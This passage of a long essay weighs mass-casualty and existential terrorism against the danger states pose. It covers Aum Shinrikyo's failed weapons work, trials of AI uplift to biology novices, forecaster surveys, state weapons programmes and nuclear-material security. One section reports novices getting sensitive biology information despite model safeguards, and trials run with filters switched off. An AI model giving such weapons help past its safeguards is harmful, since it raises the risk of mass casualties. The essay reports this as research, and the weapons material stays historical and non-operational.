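In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Kallenborn and Ackerman, like Huemer, think it almost certain that at least a handful of people want to exterminate humanity. They worry less about groups, because a group's members need a shared ideology and few ideologies support killing everyone. They identify three that might. Some apocalyptic sects believe that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin. Some radical environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. A "strong negative utilitarian", who cares only about reducing suffering, might conclude that ending all human life would be kind. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no group that has adopted this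 last view as its programme.

They then set out three ways in which terrorists could destroy humanity or bring down civilisation:

- In an existential attack, terrorists cause the catastrophe themselves, for instance with an engineered pathogen, or they trick states into a nuclear war.
- An existential spoiler is sabotage of a measure that protects humanity, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid.
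- Systemic harm is a side effect of ordinary terrorism. After a biological attack, for example, governments might restrict the research that people would need to fight the next pandemic.

An attack of the first kind would take extraordinary skill. Sabotage and side effects need much less, but they would cause a catastrophe only in very unusual circumstances. Kallenborn and Ackerman find that the ambition of such groups "has historically vastly outweighed their capability", and they judge success extremely unlikely in the near to medium term. This judgement concerns the end of civilisation, so it does not rule out an attack that kills a million people. Several of their scenarios also depend on governments, because terrorists can start a nuclear war only if states have nuclear arsenals, and systemic harm often happens because a government overreacts.

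### What has held attackers back

Aum's failure with biological weapons supports Clancy's view that the main barrier to making them has been laboratory skill. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said at the launch of his report on Aum that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The sect's head of biology had studied viruses and had little practice with bacteria.

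A group can make up for what one member does not know, but it has to recruit people who have the skill and share the aim. Aum staffed its laboratories with believers, and a sect cannot choose its believers for their scientific skill. Each additional member might also talk or leave, which is presumably one reason Aum killed a follower who tried to leave.

Materials were also an obstacle. Aum seems to have avoided the legitimate collections that supply microbes to scientists because it feared that the police could trace a purchase after an attack. It turned to worse sources and probably never got what it needed. Purchase records therefore seem to have deterred a group that was prepared to kill thousands of people, without any supplier having to refuse an order.

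Kallenborn and Ackerman expect the skill barrier to fall as biotechnology gets easier to use. Teams of school and university students now enter an annual genetic engineering competition with projects that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could have managed a few years earlier. Other specialists think the threat is overblown, because many technical obstacles remain and biologists still have a lot to learn about how genes interact. Artificial intelligence is the newest reason to expect the barrier to fall, because it might give a beginner the advice that Aum's biologists lacked.

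### Whether AI helps beginners

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

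The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models beforehand, but their only laboratory training was in safety. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

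With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a statistical model fitted afterwards to all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no difference and more than a doubling. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI found it less helpful at the end than in the second week.

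AI helped much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), 57 novices answered hard biology questions or solved design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

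These findings are compatible, because models from 2025 could supply knowledge but not practical laboratory skill, which Aum also lacked. Neither study covers people with laboratory training, who are closer to being dangerous and may know better what to ask.

Both studies also used models that are now more than a year old, and the companies rate their newer models as riskier. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach its high-risk class for biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having reached that class. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, an outside tester, describes the strongest of the three as highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks.

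Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that its model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed this judgment, urged the company to commission independent assessments. Anthropic wrote that the earlier Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* repeats the warning that people could misuse the biological abilities of models in this class to create dangerous weapons.

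These ratings are partly precautionary and don't show that a beginner with a current model would succeed in the lab. But they are a good reason not to rely on the 5.2 per cent figure for long. Whether the weapons are known or new matters for the argument about the state, since doctors have some experience with known diseases. If AI mainly helps people copy old weapons, it makes mass-casualty attacks more likely without yet creating the universal threat in Bostrom's story.

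### What forecasters expect

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, and 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but o3 did it in April 2025, within months of the survey. The median was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, and 0.4 per cent if AI companies and DNA suppliers also took strong precautions.

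Over fifty years, a constant yearly rate of 0.3 per cent would add up to about 14 per cent, and 1.5 per cent to about 53 per cent. The fifty-year estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the experts meant their conditional forecast. A newer survey suggests that forecasters don't treat the test result as decisive. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people after o3 had passed the test. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, even though the survey's definition also included outbreaks that cost a trillion dollars.

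The same people also predicted the results of the laboratory trial, and most of them overestimated the beginners. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of those with AI would finish the core tasks. Virologists overestimated the most, with a median of 40 per cent, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a newcomer. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell to 0.2 per cent. It was 0.7 per cent for a scenario in which a future trial found that people with AI succeeded five times as often as those without it.

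All these figures include laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so the risk from deliberate release must be lower. The medians are close, but individual forecasts vary widely. In the first round of the newer survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk below 0.005 per cent and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. These estimates are better than nothing, but they are too uncertain for a difference between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent to justify a police state.

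Sceptics point to earlier predictions that did not come true. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that after Aum's attacks, several American public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. Some, including Kallenborn's co-author Gary Ackerman, published surveys of what supposedly informed people expected. About 25 years after the attacks, no such event had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 tournament, 169 forecasters thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

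The decades without an attack are strong evidence against the more dramatic predictions. If the chance of an attack had been 50 per cent in every ten years, the probability of 25 years without one would have been only about 18 per cent. But the same record is very weak evidence against the modern estimates. The probability of 25 years without an attack is 93 per cent if the risk is 0.3 per cent a year, and 69 per cent even if it is 1.5 per cent. The sceptics are right that people have exaggerated this danger before, but the record can't show whether an estimate of 1 per cent a year is too high or too low.

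### Sotos's estimate of how long civilisation lasts

The formula in the previous section came from Sotos, who also tried to estimate its values. E is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation, and P is each one's yearly chance of doing so. To count towards E, they must be able to make or obtain the weapon and also deliver it. Sotos puts E at about two today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. P covers use of the weapon for any reason, including hatred, stupidity and faulty design.

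To see how far E might rise, he counted the names on scientific papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He then imagined a future in which hospitals employ a million people to engineer viruses that treat patients, and each of them has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilisation. E × P is then 0.001, and the median survival time is 0.7 divided by 0.001, or 700 years. The chance of disaster reaches 1 per cent after ten years. If the number of able people grew by 2 per cent a year, the median survival time would fall to about 135 years, according to his formula for a growing population.

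P is the weakest part of this, because Sotos has no data for it. The count of authors is not a much better guide to E, because publishing papers on genetics doesn't make anyone able to end civilisation, and no known technique would let them. Sotos also assumes that the weapon never fails and that E and P stay the same for centuries, during which people would surely improve their defences. He answers that there may be a great many possible attacks, each needing its own defence, and that people must make and distribute a remedy before the disease has spread. This is a fair reply about any one year, but a much less convincing reason to hold E constant for 700 years.

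Sotos also multiplies E by P as if skill and the wish to destroy were unrelated, and this assumption may matter more. RISE, Aum and al-Qaeda all sought biological weapons in order to kill on a very large scale. That is three known groups in about 55 years, or one every 18 years. At that rate, if every such group had a weapon that could not fail, the median wait for a catastrophe would be about 13 years. Three cases are far too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that people have been safe more because such groups were incompetent than because none existed.

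People who want to destroy the world may rarely have the patience or the colleagues to do good laboratory work. If that explains that incompetence, then Sotos's multiplication exaggerates the danger from trained biologists, and a technology that gives unskilled people the ability to do this work would be more dangerous than one that makes good biologists better.

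## The charge that governments built the weapons

The private groups that have tried to kill on a vast scale lacked skill, and some of them ran out of time. Governments have had skill, time and far more money. Critics of the state turn this into a counter-argument:

1. Governments built nearly all weapons of mass destruction.
2. They have used such weapons, and by one means or another they have killed far more people than terrorists have.
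3. Their laboratories lose materials and secrets, have accidents, and train people who may misuse what they learn.
4. Anyone who relies on governments for protection therefore adds to the danger.

Max Borders, a libertarian writer, writes in The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* that "nation-states hold all the records for mass killing". He grants Bostrom that a lone biologist in a garage could be dangerous, but he thinks people who turn to the state for protection forget that nobody regulates the regulators. His claims about history are mostly true, but it is much less clear whether his conclusion follows from them.

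### Nuclear weapons

The United States started the Manhattan Project in 1942, largely because physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The project cost about two billion dollars and employed around 130,000 people at its height. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project for that reason, but almost none of his colleagues left with him. The two bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year, and they remain the only nuclear weapons used in war.

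The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, helped by designs that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, had passed to its spies. The world's stock of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace research institute's yearly survey, puts the stock at 12,187 in January 2026. The United States and Russia own about 86 per cent of the world's warheads, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025) by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles on high alert.

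The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen since the Cold War because the United States and Russia dismantled old warheads faster than they deployed new ones. SIPRI expects this to reverse. Military stockpiles, which exclude retired warheads, already grew by about 130 during 2025, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and a month later the French president announced that he had ordered more warheads.

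Governments have also come close to setting these weapons off by mistake, putting more people at risk than any private group has. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented an explosion. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide for himself that it was a false alarm.

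### Biological weapons

Japan's army ran one of the first large biological weapons programmes from a compound near Harbin, in occupied Manchuria. Unit 731, led by the army doctor Shiro Ishii, killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments between 1936 and 1945. It also spread plague and other diseases in Chinese towns. Estimates of the resulting deaths range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, because few records survive and the war was also causing epidemics in the same districts. In 1942 the germs reportedly killed about 1,700 Japanese soldiers who advanced into an area their own side had contaminated. After the war the United States gave Ishii and his staff immunity from prosecution in return for their data.

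The Americans had begun their own biological weapons programme at Camp Detrick in Maryland in 1943. Between 1949 and 1969 the army carried out 239 secret open-air tests, some of them over American cities, mostly with substances and microbes it believed were harmless. President Richard Nixon ended the programme in November 1969. His advisers thought that nuclear weapons made biological weapons unnecessary, and that the United States had nothing to gain from perfecting a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. So a government can give up such weapons voluntarily, at least when it still has nuclear weapons.

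The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, in 1972 and then expanded its programme. It set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, as cover, and the whole programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at its height. Fear of infecting their own population did not stop the planners from including smallpox and plague, which spread from person to person. Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

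In its yearly report on arms control treaties, the U.S. State Department (2025) accuses Russia and North Korea of currently running offensive biological weapons programmes. It holds that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme, and notes that the Russian defence ministry is renovating an institute near Moscow where Soviet scientists turned viruses into weapons. It believes that North Korea has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. The charges against China and Iran are weaker. The department thinks China ran a programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s but cannot tell whether China ever got rid of it, and it worries about Chinese military research on toxins. It believes that Iran still intends to do offensive research, but does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open.

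These are one government's accusations against its rivals, and it publishes little of the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* made that complaint about the 2020 report. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) that China has always stood for the complete prohibition of weapons of mass destruction, which is hard to reconcile with its roughly 620 nuclear warheads.

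The department's record is mixed. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes a sentence from the 1984 edition that accuses the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological programme and of involvement in the use of toxins. The first accusation turned out to be correct. The second apparently referred to the "yellow rain" that refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and others later identified the yellow spots as bee droppings. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of germ weapons that no longer existed. The charge against Russia is more credible than the one against Iran, since Russia has admitted to the Soviet programme and still keeps outsiders away from its main military sites.

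### Escapes and insiders

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and the biologist Matthew Meselson at first found this plausible. He could not investigate on site until after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The KGB, the Soviet secret police, had confiscated the hospital records. A private company can also lie about a leak, but it has no power to seize hospital records.

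The influenza of 1977 killed far more people and had less to do with weapons. A strain that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared in China and the Soviet Union with its genes barely changed, which suggests it had been stored frozen. It mainly infected people under about 25, because older people had been exposed to it before. A common estimate is 700,000 deaths worldwide. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall, who reviewed the evidence in 2015, thought a failed vaccine trial was a more likely cause than an ordinary laboratory accident. Either way, the laboratories probably belonged to a government, so critics can count the deaths against the state. But people in a stateless society would also want influenza vaccines, and private firms testing them could make the same mistake.

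Borders adds Covid-19 to the list and blames "a small group of government technocrats". He assumes rather than shows that the virus came from a laboratory, and scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it did.

The anthrax letters of 2001 are a bigger problem for defenders of the state. That autumn somebody mailed anthrax to American journalists and two senators, killing five people and making 17 ill. The FBI spent years investigating the wrong man, the biologist Steven Hatfill, and the government eventually settled with him for $5.8 million. In 2008 investigators named Bruce Ivins as the culprit. He worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, the former Camp Detrick. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

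There are real doubts about the FBI's case against Ivins. In 2011 a National Research Council committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, though the evidence was consistent with its having come from a flask in Ivins's care. Some of his colleagues never believed that he could have prepared the powder in the laboratory without anyone noticing. The FBI also relied on circumstantial evidence, such as his unusual late nights in the laboratory shortly before the mailings.

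If the FBI was right, a government scientist whose job was to protect people from anthrax carried out the deadliest known biological attack by a private person. The government responded by raising biodefence spending from well under a billion dollars in 2001 to several billion a year. This gave many more people access to dangerous germs, and so increased the number able to carry out an attack. The money also paid for vaccines and stockpiles of drugs, so the spending may have made people either safer or less safe overall.

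Nuclear skills have also leaked, mostly from one state to another. Fuchs passed what he knew to the Soviet Union out of conviction. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### How many people governments have killed

Weapons of mass destruction account for only a small part of the killing by governments. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, excluding battle deaths. He included massacres, deliberate famines and deaths in labour camps. He later raised his figure for the whole century to 262 million.

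Nearly every part of that number is open to dispute. Rummel collected other people's estimates and settled on figures between the highest and the lowest, so exaggerated sources pulled his totals up. He attributed 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union. The archives that opened around 1991 record roughly 800,000 executions under Stalin and more than 1.5 million deaths in the camps. Historians who add famine and deportation mostly arrive at 6 to 20 million. Definitions matter as much as counting. Rummel added 38 million deaths when he decided that the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962 was murder and not just the result of disastrous policy, and another 50 million as a rough allowance for colonial rule.

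The charge would hold even if Rummel's first total were three times too high. Governments would still have murdered more than 50 million people, whereas terrorists killed over 400,000 between 1970 and 2017, according to the Global Terrorism Database.

Ordinary murder is a fairer comparison, though critics of the state rarely make it. The United Nations counts around 440,000 homicides a year, which at a constant rate would come to 44 million in a century. The twentieth-century total was probably lower because the world had fewer people for most of that period, but private violence is still not negligible compared with the lower estimates of state violence. However, nearly all murders involve only one or two victims, and most murderers do not want to kill strangers in large numbers.

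Rummel found that democracies murdered far fewer people than dictatorships did, and he recommended democracy rather than abolishing the state. His finding is less reassuring about weapons than about labour camps, since a democracy built the first atomic bombs and is the only state to have used them in war.

### Kemp on concentrated power

Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies at Cambridge, blames concentrated power in general. According to his book *Goliath's Curse*, as Wismayer describes it in *Humanity's Endgame*, states grow where there is food that rulers can seize and store, where a few people can monopolise the best weapons, and where everyone else finds it hard to leave. Once one state dominates by violence, its neighbours arm themselves in response. Kemp also thinks such hierarchies promote narcissists, psychopaths and schemers. He rejects Hobbes's view that people without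 a ruler live in a state of war, and cites a survey of almost 3,000 prehistoric skeletons from more than 400 sites, only one of which showed signs of mass conflict.

Kemp had applied the idea to global catastrophes in a 2021 article, which FJehn (2026) summarises in *Who shapes global risk?*. He argued that only a few very large organisations have the money and time to build a nuclear arsenal or change the climate, and that they keep the profits while everybody shares the danger. For example, 28 companies produce and maintain America's nuclear weapons. CSER, the Cambridge centre where Kemp has worked, quotes him as tracing all these risks to "secretive, unchecked, power".

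The part about secrecy fits the record very well. Hardly any American voters knew about the Manhattan Project, and hardly any Soviet citizens knew about Biopreparat. The part about personality is harder to test. In an interview in Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Kemp calls the leaders of the United States, Russia and China "a walking version of the dark triad", his term for those three personality traits. He is diagnosing them from a distance, and such leaders would be dangerous whether or not he is right.

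A model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, which FJehn also describes, gives a better reason to worry about large organisations. Someone who wants to cause a biological catastrophe has to have the idea, carry it out, test it, avoid capture and scale it up, and resources help at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that a lone attacker has a one-in-ten chance at each of five steps, and so succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. An institution with an 80 per cent chance at each step succeeds about one time in three, so lone attackers would have to try some 33,000 times as often to be equally dangerous. If better tools gave lone attackers a 50 per cent chance at each step, they would succeed about 3 per cent of the time and would need only about ten times as many attempts as the institution. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that powerful actors are the greater danger at present, but accept that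 this could change.

Kemp's remedy is more democracy. He imagines a jury of 100 randomly chosen Americans deciding in 1945 whether to test the first atomic bomb, and he is almost certain that they would have refused. His confidence seems misplaced, because a Gallup poll that August found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of dropping the bombs on Japan. The people polled were answering in wartime and had not spent days listening to experts, as Kemp's jurors would have, but the poll gives little reason to think that leaders overruled a peaceful public.

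His argument also does little to support market anarchism. FJehn counts technology companies among the powerful groups that endanger everyone, and a society without a state could still have such companies, but no government to restrain them.

### Who would pay for such weapons

A separate libertarian argument is that mass-casualty weapons depend on taxation. The philosopher Crispin Sartwell writes in *When Governments Attack* (Splice Today, 2022) that killing millions takes resources "that can only be produced through coercive taxation", and he doubts that any organisation other than a government would have developed atomic weapons. The Advocates, a libertarian group, apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They argue that these weapons are good for attacking whole populations but nearly useless for defence, so customers who wanted protection would not pay for them. A government can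 take the money by force, and the law shields it from its victims' claims. A private defence company would have to earn its money and would be liable for the harm it did, so they expect that an aggressive one would soon go out of business, though they admit that they cannot be certain of this.

Much of this history is convincing. Voluntary payments for weaponised smallpox would probably not have supported 60,000 workers. But private businesses have killed on a very large scale when killing, or indifference to death, was profitable. European and American merchants shipped about 12.5 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic, and nearly two million died on the voyage. The trade was not independent of the state, since governments chartered some of the companies and enforced ownership of the survivors, but private traders owned most of the ships and their customers paid willingly.

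Sartwell also makes his claim easier to defend by defining a government as "an armed group that controls a territory". Any group that kills millions of people with rifles and hunger will almost certainly come to control territory, which makes it a government by this definition. A group that could kill millions with a germ would not need to control more than a laboratory, so it would not have to be a government.

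The point about defence leaves out deterrence. During the Second World War, Britain tested anthrax bombs on a Scottish island so that it could retaliate if Germany used biological weapons first. Customers of a private defence company might want the same deterrent against a rival they feared. The argument about taxes depends on the weapons being expensive. Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on its programme without taxing anyone, and the case for a state concerns what happens when the price falls further.

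### Means or motives

All this evidence comes from a time when hardly anyone except a government could have killed a million people. States may have done the worst killing because they are unusually murderous or because nobody else had the means, so their record alone doesn't prove that they are more murderous than other groups.

Separating these explanations would require knowing how often each kind of actor kills when it can. The nine nuclear states have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 500 years, and one state used them in war in one of those years. The closest parallel for individuals may be airline pilots, many of whom could kill a hundred people or more on any working day. Since 1982, investigators have blamed about half a dozen crashes on a pilot's deliberate act, including the Germanwings crash of 2015, which killed 150 people. If the world had an average of 200,000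 airline pilots over that period, that is a little under one such crash per million pilots a year.

On these figures, a state with the means is a few thousand times as dangerous as a person with the means, but there are only about 200 states. If all of them had nuclear weapons and behaved like the nine nuclear states, one would use them every two or three years. A million people who behaved like pilots would carry out an attack slightly more often than that. Neither rate is very reliable. The rate for states comes from a single war in which the enemy could not strike back, and a suicidal pilot may not want to destroy a city. Airlines also screen their pilots, which nobody does for the general public. Still, the comparison shows how states can be far more dangerous than individuals, one for one, and yet pose less danger in total once enough individuals have the weapon.

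Governments also built these weapons partly because of rivalry with other states. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of Germany, and the Soviet germ programme grew on the assumption that the Americans had one. Such weapons exist largely because there are many states and no authority above them. This could be seen as a reason to have one world government or no governments at all. It is a poor reason for a single country to abolish its government, because that country would lose its own arsenal and remain within range of all the others.

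Rivalry does not explain everything, though. Stalin's victims were mostly his own subjects, and the Manhattan Project continued after the rival German program turned out to be harmless. Governments have sometimes wanted to kill enormous numbers of people who posed no military threat to them, and arguments about means do not remove this evidence about their motives.

Kemp's own theory suggests why the future might differ from the past. He thinks states grow by using weapons that a few people can monopolise. Nobody could monopolise a cheap pathogen that anyone could make, so the history of monopolised weapons cannot show who would misuse it. The record the critics cite is therefore much better evidence about the next few years than about the world that Bostrom and Huemer fear.

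It is strong evidence about those next few years. States have shown both the will and the ability to kill on this scale, while lone attackers and small groups have mostly shown only the will. Anyone who proposes giving a government more secret laboratories to protect against terrorists should have to show that the laboratories will prevent more deaths than they are likely to cause. The line between the two dangers is also less clear than either side suggests. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the private attacker who got furthest with germs learned his skills while working for the government.

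## What governments have prevented

Governments built nearly all of these weapons, but they have spent decades keeping them from everyone else. As far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had a nuclear weapon, and none has deliberately started a pandemic. Defenders of the state can claim this as a success if governments caused it.

### Attacks that never happened

Prevented attacks are harder to count than successful ones, which leave victims and usually lead to a trial. If the police stop a plot early, the only record may be a conviction for fraud, and if somebody gives up because they can't get the material, there is no record at all. Arrests over a land purchase led Aum Shinrikyo to dismantle its weapons facilities in 1990, so no official list of foiled plots would have included those arrests. Such lists can also overcount, because an agency that needs funding has a reason to count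 idle talk as a plot, and some plotters would have failed even if the police had not intervened.

The absence of attacks is also hard to interpret. No private group has set off a nuclear explosion in the 81 years since 1945. Even if the chance had been 3.6 per cent every year, there would still have been a 5 per cent probability of no explosion in 81 years. So governments may have cut a large risk to a small one, or the risk may always have been small.

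Comparing well-guarded with badly guarded bomb material is more informative. The collapse of the Soviet Union made this comparison possible, because a state with an enormous stock of such material suddenly had trouble paying its guards.

### Material for nuclear bombs

In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, thought that a small group could possibly design a crude nuclear device if given the material. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) likewise found that the main barrier is material, not expertise. A bomb needs less than 25 kilograms of weapon-grade material, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but enriching uranium takes halls full of centrifuges, and plutonium comes from reactors. Nearly all of this material is therefore in places that governments own or license.

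The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, in return for a promise to negotiate about disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency audit those members' records, seal containers, install cameras and take samples to check that governments do not divert civilian material to weapons. They can report a discrepancy, but they cannot arrest anyone.

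Inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty check whether governments are cheating, while each country is responsible for guarding its own sites against theft. The inspections also help against theft, because a country with accurate records notices when something is missing. The treaty has probably also limited the number of places worth stealing from. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American military protection also helped, since it gave countries like West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb. The treaty has had failures too. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea left, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

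After 1991, Russia failed to guard some of its nuclear material. In 1992 an engineer at a laboratory in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months, in amounts too small to show up in the laboratory's accounts. Police caught him by chance when they arrested acquaintances of his for stealing batteries. In 1993 a naval officer broke a padlock on a fuel store near Murmansk and stole pieces of submarine fuel containing about 4.5 kilograms of enriched uranium. In 1994 Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a car in Prague.

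The United States paid for fences, detectors and accounting systems at former Soviet sites, and for civilian work for weapons scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads they had inherited, and in 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, where it had been stored in a poorly protected warehouse. Russia and the United States also diluted 500 tonnes of Russian bomb uranium into fuel for power stations, enough for 20,000 bombs at 25 kilograms each. Since the mid-1990s, most police seizures of stolen bomb material have involved grams rather than kilograms. Russia's economic recovery surely helped, but the timing suggests that better security also made a difference.

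By the Center's count, the number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material fell from 40 in 2005 to 20. *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* (Roecker 2025) gives the later number as 22. By either count, a thief could now find that much material in only about half as many countries as in 2005.

### Physics or guards

Guards, fences and inspectors can control nuclear weapons because fissile material is hard to produce. They would be useless in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, where people could make a bomb from common materials. But the difficulty of producing fissile material doesn't stop anyone from stealing it once it exists, as the thefts in Russia showed.

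Those thefts didn't lead to a bomb, although there were willing buyers. Aum Shinrikyo tried to mine uranium, hire Russian nuclear scientists and buy Russian nuclear technology in the 1990s, and al-Qaeda reportedly tried to buy weapons and material from several sources. The engineer in Podolsk, who wanted money for household appliances, had no buyer. It seems partly luck that the thieves and buyers did not find each other.

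Radioactive sources, such as the cobalt and caesium that hospitals and industry use, are present in more than 150 countries and are often less secure than bomb material. An attacker could use them in a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Nobody is known to have set one off, though in 1995 Chechen rebels buried caesium with a small explosive charge in a Moscow park and told a television crew where it was. When the Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, it gained access to a cache of cobalt-60 and apparently never used it. No guards stood in its way, so part of the explanation must lie with the group itself, which may have lacked the skill or preferred guns. However, a dirty bomb would kill far fewer people than a nuclear bomb, so attackers who passed up the cobalt might still have used a nuclear bomb.

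The National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024) attributes the low probability of nuclear terrorism partly to government controls and partly to the difficulty of building a device. It does not specify how much each factor contributes, and it is probably impossible to tell.

*Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2024) concludes that a terrorist group needs either "the complicity of a state or the failure of a state" to carry out a nuclear attack. Critics of the state can fairly reply that governments created the danger they are guarding people against, but the danger would remain if they stopped guarding. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, so somebody has to look after it under any political system.

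Roecker, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), says its index shows nuclear security getting worse for the first time in the countries with the most responsibility for nuclear material. He blames growing stocks of plutonium, less openness between governments and more political violence. Russia stopped accepting most American help with its nuclear sites at the end of 2014. American spending on the core programmes grew from $1.3 billion in 2017 to $2.5 billion in 2025. But Senator Dianne Feinstein, cited by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, complained that earlier cuts had delayed work on securing and converting reactors by five years, to 2035.

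Guards can themselves be a threat. Roecker describes Ethan Melzer, who joined the US Army to advance the aims of a violent extremist group. In 2020 he gave the group details of a base in Turkey where his unit was about to move, so that others could attack it. The base reportedly houses American nuclear weapons. Melzer is serving 45 years in prison.

Mauro Miedico, the director of the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre, told UN News in May 2026 that "the threat has never been so high as it is today". His example was a dirty bomb carried by a drone, which would be much less dangerous than a nuclear explosion. The National Academies committee did not expect an imminent attack of either kind. The old protections are weakening, but the most dangerous material is still far harder to steal than it was in 1993.

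### Licences and foiled plots

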